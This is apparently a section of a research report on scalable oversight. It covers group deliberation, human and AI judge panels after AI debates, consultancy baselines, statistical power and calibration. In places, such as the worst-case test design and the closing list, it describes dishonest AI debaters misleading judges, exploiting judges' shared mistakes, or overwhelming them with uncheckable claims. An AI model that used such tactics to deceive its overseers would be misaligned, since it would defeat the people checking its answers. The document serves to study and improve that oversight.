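Members should answer privately before they talk, giving a verdict, a probability and their reasons. The experimenter can then calculate the "truth wins" benchmark for each group and see which members changed their minds. Private answers also preserve ideas that might disappear once someone else has spoken. Levine and Smith describe simulations and experiments in which people searched for the best solution to a complicated problem. When everyone communicated freely, they often settled on the first fairly good solution and missed better ones. The experimenter should not show the private answers to the group at the start, because a visible 4–1 split may discourage the one person who noticed something the others missed.

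A facilitator can ask each member for one piece of evidence that nobody has mentioned and one that counts against their own answer. The first request addresses hidden profiles, and the second addresses the one-sided disclosure in the juror model. The facilitator can also help by repeating unshared facts, as leaders did in some hidden-profile research. The facilitator must not know the correct answer, because their expression could reveal it. An untrained facilitator may also become the talkative member whose opinion decides the group's answer, so a written list of prompts is safer and easier to use consistently across groups.

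Time limits should allow a reply to the last new argument. Students in the Pittsburgh experiment could end the chat early if everyone agreed to. This saves time on questions that everyone can answer, but in the juror model, agreement keeps the remaining evidence hidden. A reasonable compromise is to let a group finish early only after someone has stated the best case for the other answer. Researchers could test this rule by imposing it on a random half of the groups.

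Three to five members is a sensible group size. On the letters-to-numbers problems, groups of three, four and five all did better than pairs and didn't differ from each other. Larger groups are more likely to include someone who knows the answer, but they leave less time for each member to speak. If 10% of individuals can solve a problem, the truth-wins model predicts that 27% of three-person groups and 41% of five-person groups will solve it, so a fifth member may be useful on very hard questions. Results from the 2018 crowd suggest that an experimenter with 25 people can usually do better with five separate groups than with one large one. Five groups working on the same question give five independent verdicts, and a vote among them can still correct a group that got it wrong.

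The evidence on whether to require consensus is mixed. Burdea and Woon cite an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2015) in which majority rule produced worse judgements on general-knowledge questions than other rules, and one by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) in which a simple majority did at least as well as unanimity. A consensus requirement gives a lone dissenter some power, since the others can't finish without her. But they may wear her down instead of answering her argument, and no one could tell from the unanimous verdict that this had happened.

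Experimenters can ask each member for a final private answer after the group has agreed, to find out whether she changed her mind. A member who signs a unanimous verdict and then privately gives the other answer has conceded without being persuaded. Paying members for the accuracy of their private answers gives them a reason to report what they believe. The experimenter can then score both the group's verdict and a majority vote of the final private answers from a single discussion.

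## Panels of judges after an AI debate

Most research on voting and discussion has studied groups that answer quiz questions, solve puzzles or choose between candidates. A panel that oversees an AI system would first read two debaters arguing for opposite answers. Its members might have little to teach each other, because they have all read the same arguments. Carro and colleagues tested this with people and with AI models as judges, and reported the results in October 2026 in an extended version of a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

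### Five experiments with people

The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507. They dropped those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and where one belief group was too large, they removed some of its members at random. A session had up to five steps:

1. The participant chose between two general statements about an unfamiliar technology, which revealed whether they held the true or the false general belief.
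2. They chose between two specific statements about it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a three-round debate over the specific statements. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 had written the speeches for each round at the same time, using at most 100 words each.
4. They chose between the specific statements again and gave a new confidence rating.
5. In two of the experiments, they joined a chat room, discussed the question and then chose a third time.

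In the consultancy experiment, participants questioned a single copy of the model instead of reading a debate. In another experiment, step 4 was about a different pair of statements on the same technology, to test whether the debate had changed people's wider beliefs. These are the percentages of people who chose the true statement:

| Experiment | People | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
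|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, one judge | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The five groups add up to 493 people, and the paper doesn't account for the other 14.

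### What the debates achieved

Among people who judged alone, debate corrected 19 of the 54 who started out wrong (35%) and misled 4 of the 38 who started out right (11%). The gain in accuracy is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). Consultancy corrected 41% of wrong verdicts and reversed 44% of right ones, so people were about as likely to abandon a right verdict as a wrong one. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, more than it did after debate.

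The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. People in both discussion experiments also read a debate and gave a verdict before they entered the chat room, and their gains were 11 and 4 points. Across all three experiments, the share of people who were right rose from 48.5% (157 of 324) before the debate to 58.6% (190 of 324) afterwards. The single judges had an unusually low starting score, and some of their improvement may have come from unsure people changing their answers when asked again. Nobody answered twice without a debate, so the size of that effect is unknown.

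The three experiments may also have attracted different people. Carro and colleagues report randomly assigning participants to questions, but they don't report randomly assigning them to experiments. Average pay ranged from £10.40 an hour in the rooms with AI models to £17.50 in the human discussion rooms. Consultancy was also a separate experiment, and its comparison with debate is imprecise. Single judges were 9 points more accurate after debate than people after consultancy, with a rough 95% interval from −6 to 24.

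Debate most helped people with the false general belief, but their accuracy stayed below 50% in every experiment. Single judges with the false belief went from 20% to 44% correct, while those with the true belief went from 62% to 70%. Carro and colleagues add that people with the false belief had more room to improve because they started with low scores, and that none of the changes within a belief group is significant after correction for multiple tests.

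The evidence that debate changed wider beliefs is also weak. Some people read about one question and then answered a related one. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People answered 58.4% of these related questions correctly, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The paper suggests that the benefit carries over, because accuracy was close to that of people who answered the question they had read about. But the interval for that difference runs from −15 to 13 points, which is too wide to show that the two groups were similarly accurate.

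### Whether voting gave the largest gain

Carro and colleagues later simulated votes by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting the verdicts each person had given alone. The majority was right in 31 groups before the debate (43.1%) and 45 afterwards (62.5%). When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, 33 groups were right before the debate (45.8%) and 47 afterwards (65.3%). They conclude that voting produced the largest gains of any group procedure.

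Majority voting gained more than the human discussion rooms, but their final scores were nearly the same. Majority voting rose 19 points, from 43.1% to 62.5%, and people in the discussion rooms rose 10 points, from 52.0% to 62.2%. Almost all of the difference in gains comes from the starting scores. The final score matters more to an overseer than the gain, because a lower starting score makes the gain larger without making the final verdict more likely to be right.

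Majority voting also exaggerates a change in individual accuracy that crosses 50%, as the jury theorem implies. If three independent judges are each right 48.5% of the time, their majority is right 47.7% of the time. At 58.6% each, it is right 62.8% of the time. Voting therefore turns an individual gain of 10 points into a gain of 15, but after the debate the majority is only 4 points more accurate than a single judge. The actual majority score after the debate, 62.5%, is almost exactly as predicted. Before the debate, about three fewer groups had a correct majority than predicted, which could easily be chance.

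The advantage over a single judge may be even smaller. The paper gives a pooled individual accuracy of 61.3%, which appears to leave out the people who talked with AI models. Majority voting adds only about one point to that. The fairest comparison would be with the 216 members of the 72 groups. The paper doesn't give their accuracy, but based on its counts of changed verdicts, it rose by 13 points. The groups gained 19 points, so they again improved more than their members did.

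Weighting votes by confidence gave the correct answer for two more groups than majority voting did, both before and after the debate, which is too small a difference to tell whether weighting helps. The method comes from research on groups of AI models. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), the method's inventors found that votes weighted by recalibrated confidence did slightly better than unweighted votes or votes weighted by raw confidence. Carro and colleagues weighted people's votes by raw confidence.

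Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Raising the cut-off to 85 improved accuracy by only one more percentage point and kept 28% of the verdicts. The ratings can't measure calibration because the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a rating of 85 doesn't mean the judge saw an 85% chance of being right.

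The composition of a group mattered more than the voting rule. In 36 of the groups, most members held the true general belief, and the majority was right after the debate in 30 of them. In the other 36, most members held the false belief, and the majority was right in 15. Sorting the same people into different groups would change these totals somewhat. Averaging the result over every possible group of three who read the same debate would remove this variation and include the 108 people whom the 72 groups left out.

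### Why discussion added nothing

In the human discussion rooms, 13 of 127 people changed their answer after talking, six from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71 even though accuracy did not improve.

Each room held two to four people according to the main text, or three to four according to an appendix. One of the researchers coordinated the chat. They opened it, posted neutral prompts encouraging everyone to take part, and closed it after 3 to 10 minutes. The prompts were written in advance, but the researchers had also written the questions, so a coordinator may have known the answer.

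Panel members probably had little to learn from each other. They had all read the same debate about a subject they didn't know, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. If one debater claimed that a market for supersonic flights already existed and the other denied it, nobody on the panel could check. The live crowd that estimated the height of the Eiffel Tower did benefit from discussion, but its members could at least compare ways of estimating it.

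Discussion is more useful when members know different things, though they may need help using what they know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task in which they had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. In two thirds of the groups, an AI model followed the chat and stepped in when it judged this would help. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. The model wasn't told which candidate was best.

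Groups with this help chose correctly 56.5% of the time (52 of 92), compared with 32.6% (15 of 46) without it. The result was the same whether the AI model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with AI help were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the groups without help that were counted as wrong may therefore have had two members who chose correctly. Private messages didn't lead members to reveal significantly more of their unshared information about the best candidate. Part of the improvement may come from more agreement rather than better judgement. Counting individual answers would separate the two.

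### One person and two AI models

In the mixed rooms, each participant talked with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Carro and colleagues had one model start from the true general belief and the other from the false one, and each argued for the matching specific statement. Each speaker had three turns of up to 50 words. The researchers didn't tell participants who or what they were talking to.

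After the discussion, nine people had changed from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, which is not a significant difference. Because the models took opposite sides, the session resembled a second, shorter debate more than a conversation among jurors. The models gave the same answer after the discussion in only about a third of the rooms. In the others, a majority vote would have repeated the person's answer.

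The AI models also lost most of their gains from the debate during the discussion that followed. Accuracy among models with the true belief rose from 84% to 99% after the debate, then fell to 88% after the discussion. Among those with the false belief, it rose from 22% to 33%, then fell to 24%. The models' confidence stayed between 84 and 89 throughout, so it would have been little help to a person deciding which model to trust.

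People may respond differently when AI advisers agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AI systems that were each right exactly 70% of the time. People did better with three advisers than with one, but no better with five than with three. They relied too much on the advisers when most of them agreed, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to go along. Wide disagreement confused people. A mixed panel could therefore benefit from one AI judge that dissents, but the two models in the mixed rooms opposed each other, so people had no majority to resist.

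People and AI systems can also share the work without talking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and human raters 75.1%. The researchers used the AI's ratings where it was confident and human ratings for the rest. On the cases that went to people, they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%, so the combination was more accurate than the AI alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) likewise found that on 122 cases where confidence was low, procedures that combined people and AI beat either alone. Giving people AI assistance did not clearly improve on combining the AI's answers with those of unassisted people.

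*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes another option, in which a person and an AI system answer separately and a second person decides if they disagree. When the AI is as accurate as the people, this does at least as well as a human majority vote and takes less human effort. If the AI and both people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the second person has to decide only 48% of questions. None of these studies included a debater who tried to mislead both the person and the AI, so an oversight experiment would still need to test whether the same arguments fool them both.

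### Panels of AI judges

Debate rarely helped AI judges that had no assigned belief. GPT-5.2 was the only one of the five commercial models to improve significantly, with its accuracy rising from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, but this drop is not significant. All three small open models also got worse, though only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72% to 48%, is significant. The order of the arguments strongly affected two of these small models. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second. Copies of such a model would tend to make this mistake together, so a vote among them couldn't correct it unless different copies saw different orders.

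For the panels, Carro and colleagues instructed each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. They used panels of three and seven, and the majority always had one member more than the minority. For every debate, they ran one panel in which most judges held the true belief and one in which most held the false belief. The plain panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the diverse panels, the researchers drew each judge at random from five models and gave it a persona with a gender, religion, race and other traits. These are the percentages right:

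| Panel | Before | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, majority vote | 50.5 | 53.8 | |
| 7 copies, majority vote | 52.5 | 56.3 | |
| 3 copies, weighted vote | 52.5 | 55.3 | |
| 7 copies, weighted vote | 63.1 | 62.1 | |
| 3 copies, forced consensus | 50.8 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| 3 copies, free discussion | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| 7 copies, free discussion | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
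| 3 diverse judges, free discussion | 59.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| 7 diverse judges, free discussion | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

The rows for free discussion score each judge separately, and the others score the group's decision.

Forced consensus significantly lowered accuracy (*p* = 0.022), mainly in panels where most judges held the true belief. Discussion moved 24 panels from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. But the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, as about 16 of the 386 panels (4.1%) did, so up to 16 of the 24 may have failed to agree rather than agreed on the false statement. An overseer would want to tell these outcomes apart, because a panel's failure to agree is at least a warning.

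Larger panels were not reliably more accurate. None of the differences in final accuracy between three and seven judges is significant, and the high score for weighted votes among seven copies was already present before the debate. The design also made it hard for panel size to matter. Suppose judges with the true belief are right 95% of the time and those with the false belief 5% of the time. Half of the panels have a majority with the false belief, so majority voting is right exactly 50% of the time on average, regardless of the number of judges. The copies came fairly close to this pattern. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether more judges would help when nobody has fixed their beliefs.

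Confidence was also a poor guide to whether an AI judge was right when the judge held a false belief. Judges with the true belief were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 83% to 89% of the time. For judges with the false belief, the range was 10% to 37%, below the 50% expected if confidence were unrelated to being right, because they were most confident in answers that fitted the belief they had been given.

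### Giving in to the majority

The copies acting as judges tended to follow the majority. In panels of three with free discussion, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 54% for the minority and 5% for the majority. Both differences are significant.

The paper's suggestion that false positions were more persuasive than true ones is less certain. In panels of three copies, minority judges with the true belief gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while minority judges with the false belief switched to the correct answer 18% of the time. After correction for multiple tests, the difference in how often the two groups changed their minds was not significant with either free discussion or forced consensus. It was also not significant when the researchers accounted for the judges'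 confidence (*p* = 0.22). They also suggest that the difference may have arisen because models with the false belief held to it more firmly, even though they received the same kind of instruction.

The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Minority judges with the false belief adopted the correct answer more often than those with the true belief abandoned it (26% versus 19% in panels of three, and 28% versus 11% in panels of seven). The change from plain to diverse panels was significant for panels of seven (*p* < 0.001) but not for panels of three (*p* = 0.21).

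Seven diverse judges also gained 6 points from discussion (*p* = 0.006), though half of this made up for a 3-point drop after the debate. The study can't isolate the cause of the improvement, because the diverse panels varied both models and personas. Personas may matter on their own, since *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that they made one model considerably more accurate. The instructions may also have worked less well on diverse judges, who were more accurate before the debate and held the false belief less consistently when assigned it. Some may have known the right answer and told the others.

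Mixing models doesn't always help. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap*, had AI models of different ability discuss questions and found that accuracy could fall, even when the stronger models were in the majority. Models often gave up correct answers after reading what others had written. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), an AI group's result could depend on whether a single member joined the majority, which helped if the majority had the better answer and hurt otherwise. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) offers a simple model in which a group's success depends on how accurate its members are alone and how often they withhold disagreement.

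These studies also give a reason to try voting before adding discussion. *Debate or Vote* (2025) concludes that most of the benefit credited to discussion among AI models comes from collecting several answers. For one small model, majority voting alone raised average accuracy on seven tests from 72% to 77%. Carro and colleagues didn't test votes among diverse judges, so it isn't clear whether their best AI panels needed the discussion.

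### Building a better test

The evidence so far suggests that a jury is harder to fool than one judge only if its members don't share the same false belief.

A follow-up with people should form its panels before anyone reads a debate. The experimenter could assign panels of three at random to one of four conditions:

1. Members read the same debate, then think again alone for ten minutes.
2. Members read the same debate, then discuss it for ten minutes.
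3. Members read different debates on the same question, then think again alone.
4. Members read different debates on the same question, then discuss them.

Each judge would give a private verdict before the debate, after it and at the end. At each stage, the experimenter would take the majority of each panel's private verdicts, so that discussion and voting are scored on the same measure. Comparing the second condition with the first would show what talking adds beyond extra time. The third and fourth would show whether a panel does better when a misleading argument reaches only some of its members, and whether members can then use what the others have read. A fifth group that answers twice without a debate would show how many people change their minds anyway.

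A coordinator who doesn't know the answer should run the discussions. An AI facilitator like the one Córdova and colleagues used could do this the same way for every panel. Before collecting any data, the researchers should fix the voting rule, the confidence weights and how they will treat panels that can't agree.

Experiments on AI panels should vary models and personas separately. The judges would be either copies of one model or different models, with or without personas, giving four kinds of panel. Each panel should both vote and discuss. The number of judges with a false belief should also vary between panels, because a fixed majority of one hides most of what a larger panel could contribute. In panels that mix humans and AI, the AI judges should choose their own side after reading the debate, and half of the human participants should know that they are talking to AI.

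In all of these experiments, the debaters would still argue for statements the researchers picked. Carro and colleagues point out that their results therefore describe average rather than worst-case performance. To get closer to the worst case, the experimenter could give the dishonest debater several false statements, reveal how earlier panels voted on them, and let it choose which one to defend. If a panel of seven still beats a single judge under those conditions, the extra judges are protecting against a debater who is looking for their shared mistakes.

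## Comparing conditions and counting the evidence

Suppose a panel is right 84% of the time after a debate. To tell whether the debate helped, the experimenter has to estimate how often the panel's members would have been right without it, and how likely a difference at least that large would be by chance.

### What to compare debate with

Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it can tell the experimenter |
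|---|---|
| The judge alone | Whether the debate helped at all |
| Consultancy | Whether an opponent helps when the adviser is wrong half the time |
| The judge with full access | How much the judge still misses after the debate |
| The best individual in a group | Whether the panel was worth assembling |

The accuracy of judges working alone marks the bottom of a scale, and the accuracy of judges with full access marks the top. In the debates by Michael and colleagues, judges started close to 50%, and perfect judging would have scored about 92.5%. Debate reached 84%, which is 80% of the way up, and consultancy reached 74%, which is 56%. The top of the scale is only an estimate from the debaters' ratings of the answer key, but an experimenter could measure it by giving some judges the whole story.

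Kenton and colleagues compared conditions using AI judges. When only the debaters could read a text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all the judges did better when they read the text themselves. When nobody had extra information, debate significantly helped GPT-3.5 (*p* = 0.037) but not Gemini Pro 1.0 (*p* = 0.1), and it made Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debater, less accurate. Kenton and colleagues would have counted it as strong evidence for debate if judges had done clearly better with debate than alone, and ideally as well as with full access to the text. They concluded that their results met neither standard.

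The best individual in a group is easy to overrate. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and answer ten questions, the highest of their three scores will average 73%, even though all three are equally skilled. A majority vote, at 65%, would look worse than the "best member". To avoid this, the experimenter can pick the best member on one set of questions and compare that person with the group on another.

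### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Suppose judges are right 65% of the time alone, 65% after a debate and 55% after a consultancy. Debate beats consultancy by 10 points but doesn't make judges more accurate than they are alone. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions with images. Consultancy was significantly worse than the other conditions, but debate was not significantly different from the judge answering alone (*p* = 0.11).

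Consultancy does badly partly because the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant defended the wrong answer. Their overall accuracy of 74% implies about 88% when the consultant defended the right one. If these two rates stayed the same for a consultant who was right a share *h* of the time, judges' overall accuracy would be 0.60 + 0.28*h*. Consultancy would match debate's 84% when *h* was about 86%, and beat it above that. This estimate is rough because judges would probably trust a more reliable consultant more.

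*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of an AI model is structured like a consultancy, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But in everyday use the model chooses its own answer, and Fabien Roger (2024) calls this arrangement *Open consultancy*. He argues that it can work even with AI systems that may be trying to deceive people, as long as developers train them to give the most convincing answers and justifications they can.

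Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy without such training. On the hidden-text tasks, consultants chose the correct answer 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate than in debates where one side chose its answer. But a judge who always agreed with these consultants would also be right 88% of the time, without catching any errors. Judges in open consultancy were about equally likely to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In the matching debates, they rejected wrong answers much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often. If the verdicts are used to train the model, this tradeoff may be worthwhile, because every accepted error rewards the model for making it.

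Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery therefore argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They propose the agent score difference, which is an AI's score when it argues for the true answer minus its score when it argues for the false one. If a judge always agrees with the AI, the difference is zero. When each win scores one point and both answers are assigned equally often, the agent score difference equals the truth-tracking difference *p* − *q*, which in the human experiment is 0.68 for debate and about 0.48 for consultancy. In that case it adds no information to the accuracy score, but it is more useful when the advisers choose their own answers.

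Studies of debate use different kinds of consultancy. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an AI model wrote and defended its own answer to a coding or logic task, and the debate condition added a critic that could agree or disagree. This design measures what an independent critic adds without forcing either model to defend a mistake. A gain over this kind of consultancy isn't comparable with a gain over a consultant who is wrong half the time.

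### How many judgements are enough

Researchers usually call a difference significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. Power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant difference when there is a real one of a given size. For 80% power, each condition needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

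independent judgements, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To tell 74% from 84%, the experimenter needs 7.85 × (0.1924 + 0.1344) / 0.01, or about 256 judgements in each condition. To tell 79% from 84%, the number rises to about 940.

Judges who talk to each other give less information than the same number of separate judges. If groups have *m* members whose answers correlate at ρ, the experimenter should multiply the sample size needed for separate judges by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For groups of three and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, so each condition needs about 410 people, or 137 groups. If discussion brings members closer to agreement and raises the correlation to 0.7, each condition needs about 615 people.

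Published experiments are much smaller. The last column gives the real difference that each had an 80% chance of detecting:

| Comparison | Sample sizes | Difference found | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, consultancy and debate | 96 and 154 | 10 points | 15 points |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy and debate | 80 and 92 | 9 points | 21 points |
| Córdova and colleagues, groups without and with AI help | 46 and 92 groups | 24 points | 24 points |

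If the true accuracies were 74% and 84%, an experiment the size of Michael and colleagues' would produce a significant difference only about 46% of the time. Significant results from small experiments also tend to exaggerate the real effect. In this experiment, a difference had to be at least about 10 points to be significant, so if the real benefit of debate were 5 points, any significant result in its favour would be at least twice the real benefit.

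Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 people across all five experiments. They based this on a test of whether the procedure's effect depends on people's prior beliefs, and they assumed a "medium" effect. With right-or-wrong answers, an effect of that size means that the accuracy gap between the two belief groups for a given procedure typically differs from the average gap across procedures by about 25 percentage points. The calculation is therefore little help in judging whether 172 people are enough to compare debate with consultancy.

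### What counts as one observation

The formula for *n* assumes independent judgements, but several verdicts can come from the same person, room or debate, or answer the same question. Such verdicts tend to be right or wrong together, and an analysis that ignores this will make the result look more certain than it is.

Carro and colleagues accounted for participants sharing rooms by calculating each room's net change in right answers and then randomly reversing the signs of these changes many times. The *p*-value is the share of reversals that give a total at least as far from zero as the real one. Suppose discussion changes the number of right answers in five rooms by +2, +2, +1, +1 and −1. Reversing the signs room by room gives *p* = 0.25. If the analyst instead treated these changes as coming from seven independent people, six of whom improved and one of whom got worse, *p* would be 0.125,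 and the same conversations would seem to provide stronger evidence.

Repeated questions can matter even more. Carro and colleagues collected over 75,000 decisions from AI judges on the same 100 items. If 75,000 decisions in a single condition were spread evenly over 100 items, with a correlation of 0.3 between decisions on the same item, they would provide about as much evidence as 330 independent decisions. Adding more judges could not raise this above 100/0.3, or about 333. Carro and colleagues therefore grouped the AI panels' results by item in their tests. Using the same questions in every condition also helps, because each question's difficulty then affects both sides of the comparison.

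In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, about 92 people judged each of the four detective stories. If verdicts on the same story correlated at only 0.05, the design effect for speaking order would be about 5.6, and the 369 verdicts would provide only as much information as about 66 independent ones. The evidence that slanted arguments work is stronger, because each story had slanted debates on both sides. But the main analysis has no term for the individual debate, and about five people judged each slanted one. A correlation of 0.1 within debates would widen the 95% interval for the effect from 3–14 points to roughly 2–15, which still excludes zero.

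Michael and colleagues found little sign that some stories were consistently easier than others when they compared how much verdicts varied within each story with how much they varied overall. With fewer than three debates per story on average, this comparison probably couldn't detect a modest correlation between verdicts on the same story, but a correlation of 0.1 would increase the sample size needed by only about 20%.

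### Before and after, or one group against another

A before-and-after design compares people with themselves, so lasting differences in skill cancel out and the experiment needs fewer people. But the measured change includes any that would have occurred if people had answered twice without deliberating. A between-group design avoids this problem if the experimenter assigns people to conditions at random.

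Carro and colleagues mainly tested debate and consultancy separately, comparing each with its own starting score. Accuracy rose significantly after debate and did not rise after consultancy. This doesn't establish that debate did better, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. Establishing that would require testing the difference directly.

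The estimated benefit of debate depends on whether one compares final accuracy or the change in accuracy. Final accuracy was 9 points higher after debate, a difference that could easily be chance. The change in accuracy was 19 points better, with a rough 95% interval from 2 to 36 before any correction for multiple tests. The two estimates differ because the debate group started 10 points lower. If it started lower by chance, some of its gain was probably regression to the mean. A better design would assign people at random and compare their final verdicts, adjusting for their first ones.

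### Correcting for many tests

If an experimenter runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Several of these studies correct for this with the Holm method. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. No corrected value may be lower than the one before it.

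Liu and colleagues tested four ways of slanting an argument: giving one side longer speeches, presenting information early to anchor the judge, using jargon, and using logical fallacies. The uncorrected *p*-values were 0.052, 0.105, 0.201 and 0.201, and the smallest rose to 0.21 after correction. The combined effect is significant (*p* = 0.002), but none of the four is significant by itself. Each kind of slant appeared in only a quarter of the slanted debates, so the separate tests had less data. Longer speeches had the largest estimated effect, 11 points against 7 to 9 for the others, but the study gives no good reason to think they work better.

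Correction can also greatly change the *p*-value of a result that remains significant. The gain in the single-judge debates by Carro and colleagues has a published *p*-value of 0.028, but without correction it would be about 0.003.

The size of the correction for multiple comparisons depends on which comparisons the researchers planned. Michael and colleagues had four conditions, which make six possible pairs. If all six mattered equally, the correction would raise their *p*-value from 0.04 to 0.24. Julian Michael replied that his team had expected this particular difference. That is a good reason not to correct the *p*-value, but readers can check such a claim only against a dated public plan.

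### Scoring confidence

The Brier score averages the squared gaps between confidence and result. Suppose Ana is right on 70 of 100 questions and always says she is 70% sure. Ben is right on 75 and always says he is 99% sure.

- Ana's score is 0.70 × 0.30² + 0.30 × 0.70² = 0.210.
- Ben's score is 0.75 × 0.01² + 0.25 × 0.99² = 0.245.

A lower Brier score is better, so Ana scores better even though Ben is right more often. Ben would have scored 0.188 by always saying 75%, and his overconfidence adds (0.99 − 0.75)², or 0.058. Experimenters should also report accuracy, since the Brier score combines it with calibration.

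A calibration table sorts verdicts by stated confidence and checks how many in each group were right. Here is an invented example with 200 verdicts:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–64% | 50 | 56% | 60% | 4 points |
| 65–79% | 40 | 72% | 75% | 3 points |
| 80–94% | 50 | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| 95–100% | 60 | 98% | 85% | 13 points |

These judges are slightly underconfident when unsure and clearly overconfident when nearly certain. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of verdicts, is 7 points, usually written as 0.07.

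Michael and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.11 for human debates and 0.17 for human consultancies. Part of each figure is due to chance, because even perfectly calibrated judges won't be right on exactly 70% of a small group of verdicts they gave with 70% confidence. If verdicts were spread evenly over five groups, perfectly calibrated judges would show an error of about 0.06 with 154 verdicts and 0.07 with 96. Debate still has the lower error after allowing for this, but experimenters should account for chance when comparing samples of very different sizes.

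If more confident verdicts are more often correct, an overseer can improve accuracy by accepting only those. In the invented example, the 200 verdicts are 76% accurate overall. Keeping only those with at least 80% confidence raises accuracy to 84% but leaves 55% of the cases. Raising the cut-off to 95% confidence leaves 30% of the cases and increases accuracy by only one more percentage point, to 85%.

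In the study by Carro and colleagues, the strictest cut-off discarded 72% of the verdicts. The discarded verdicts were right about 56% of the time, and an overseer would still need another way to decide those cases. In the human debates by Michael and colleagues, a 95% cut-off would have raised accuracy by only 4 points. The experimenter should fix the cut-off before seeing the results, or choose it on one set of questions and test it on another. Checking which mistakes remain is also useful, since a skilled liar may make a judge very confident in a wrong verdict.

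### Checking a finished study

These questions are useful when reading a debate experiment:

- Did the researchers publish their main comparison, sample size and exclusion rules before collecting data? Liu and colleagues did, and listed where they departed from the plan. Their striking result about speaking order was not one of the planned hypotheses, so it deserves more caution than the result about slanted arguments.
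- How many people did the researchers leave out, and when? Liu and colleagues excluded 8% of their participants, and Carro and colleagues about 27%. Both studies checked people's attention after they had read the debate, so the condition could have influenced who failed. Results with everyone included would show whether the exclusions matter.
- Is there a judge-alone condition, or at least a verdict from before the debate? Without one, debate may look good only because consultancy did harm.
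- Are the results split by whether the adviser defended the true or the false answer? Judges were right in 80% of GPT-4's consultancies, which sounds reassuring. But they were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one, probably because GPT-4 was bad at lying. A better liar could make that 80% disappear.
- How many different questions, debates and rooms did the verdicts come from, and did the analysis allow for them?
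- Do the researchers treat a non-significant difference as evidence that two things are the same? Carro and colleagues did this with their related questions. To show that two accuracies near 60% are within 5 points of each other, a study would need about 1,600 people in each condition.

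## How far results from people carry over to AI debate

Even a faultless experiment with human debaters is only about human debaters. Anyone who applies its result to AI debate assumes that nothing important changes when AI systems make the speeches, but several things do:

- AI debaters may have more skill. They may expose mistakes that people would miss, or make false arguments that people couldn't invent.
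- They may be more persuasive, whichever side they defend.
- They write much faster, so they can give the judge more claims than anyone could check.
- Both debaters are usually copies of one model. Because they share the same training, they may overlook the same flaw.
- Developers train them to win. A student debater may argue a few dozen rounds in a study, while a model can argue many thousands in front of the same judge and keep whatever works.

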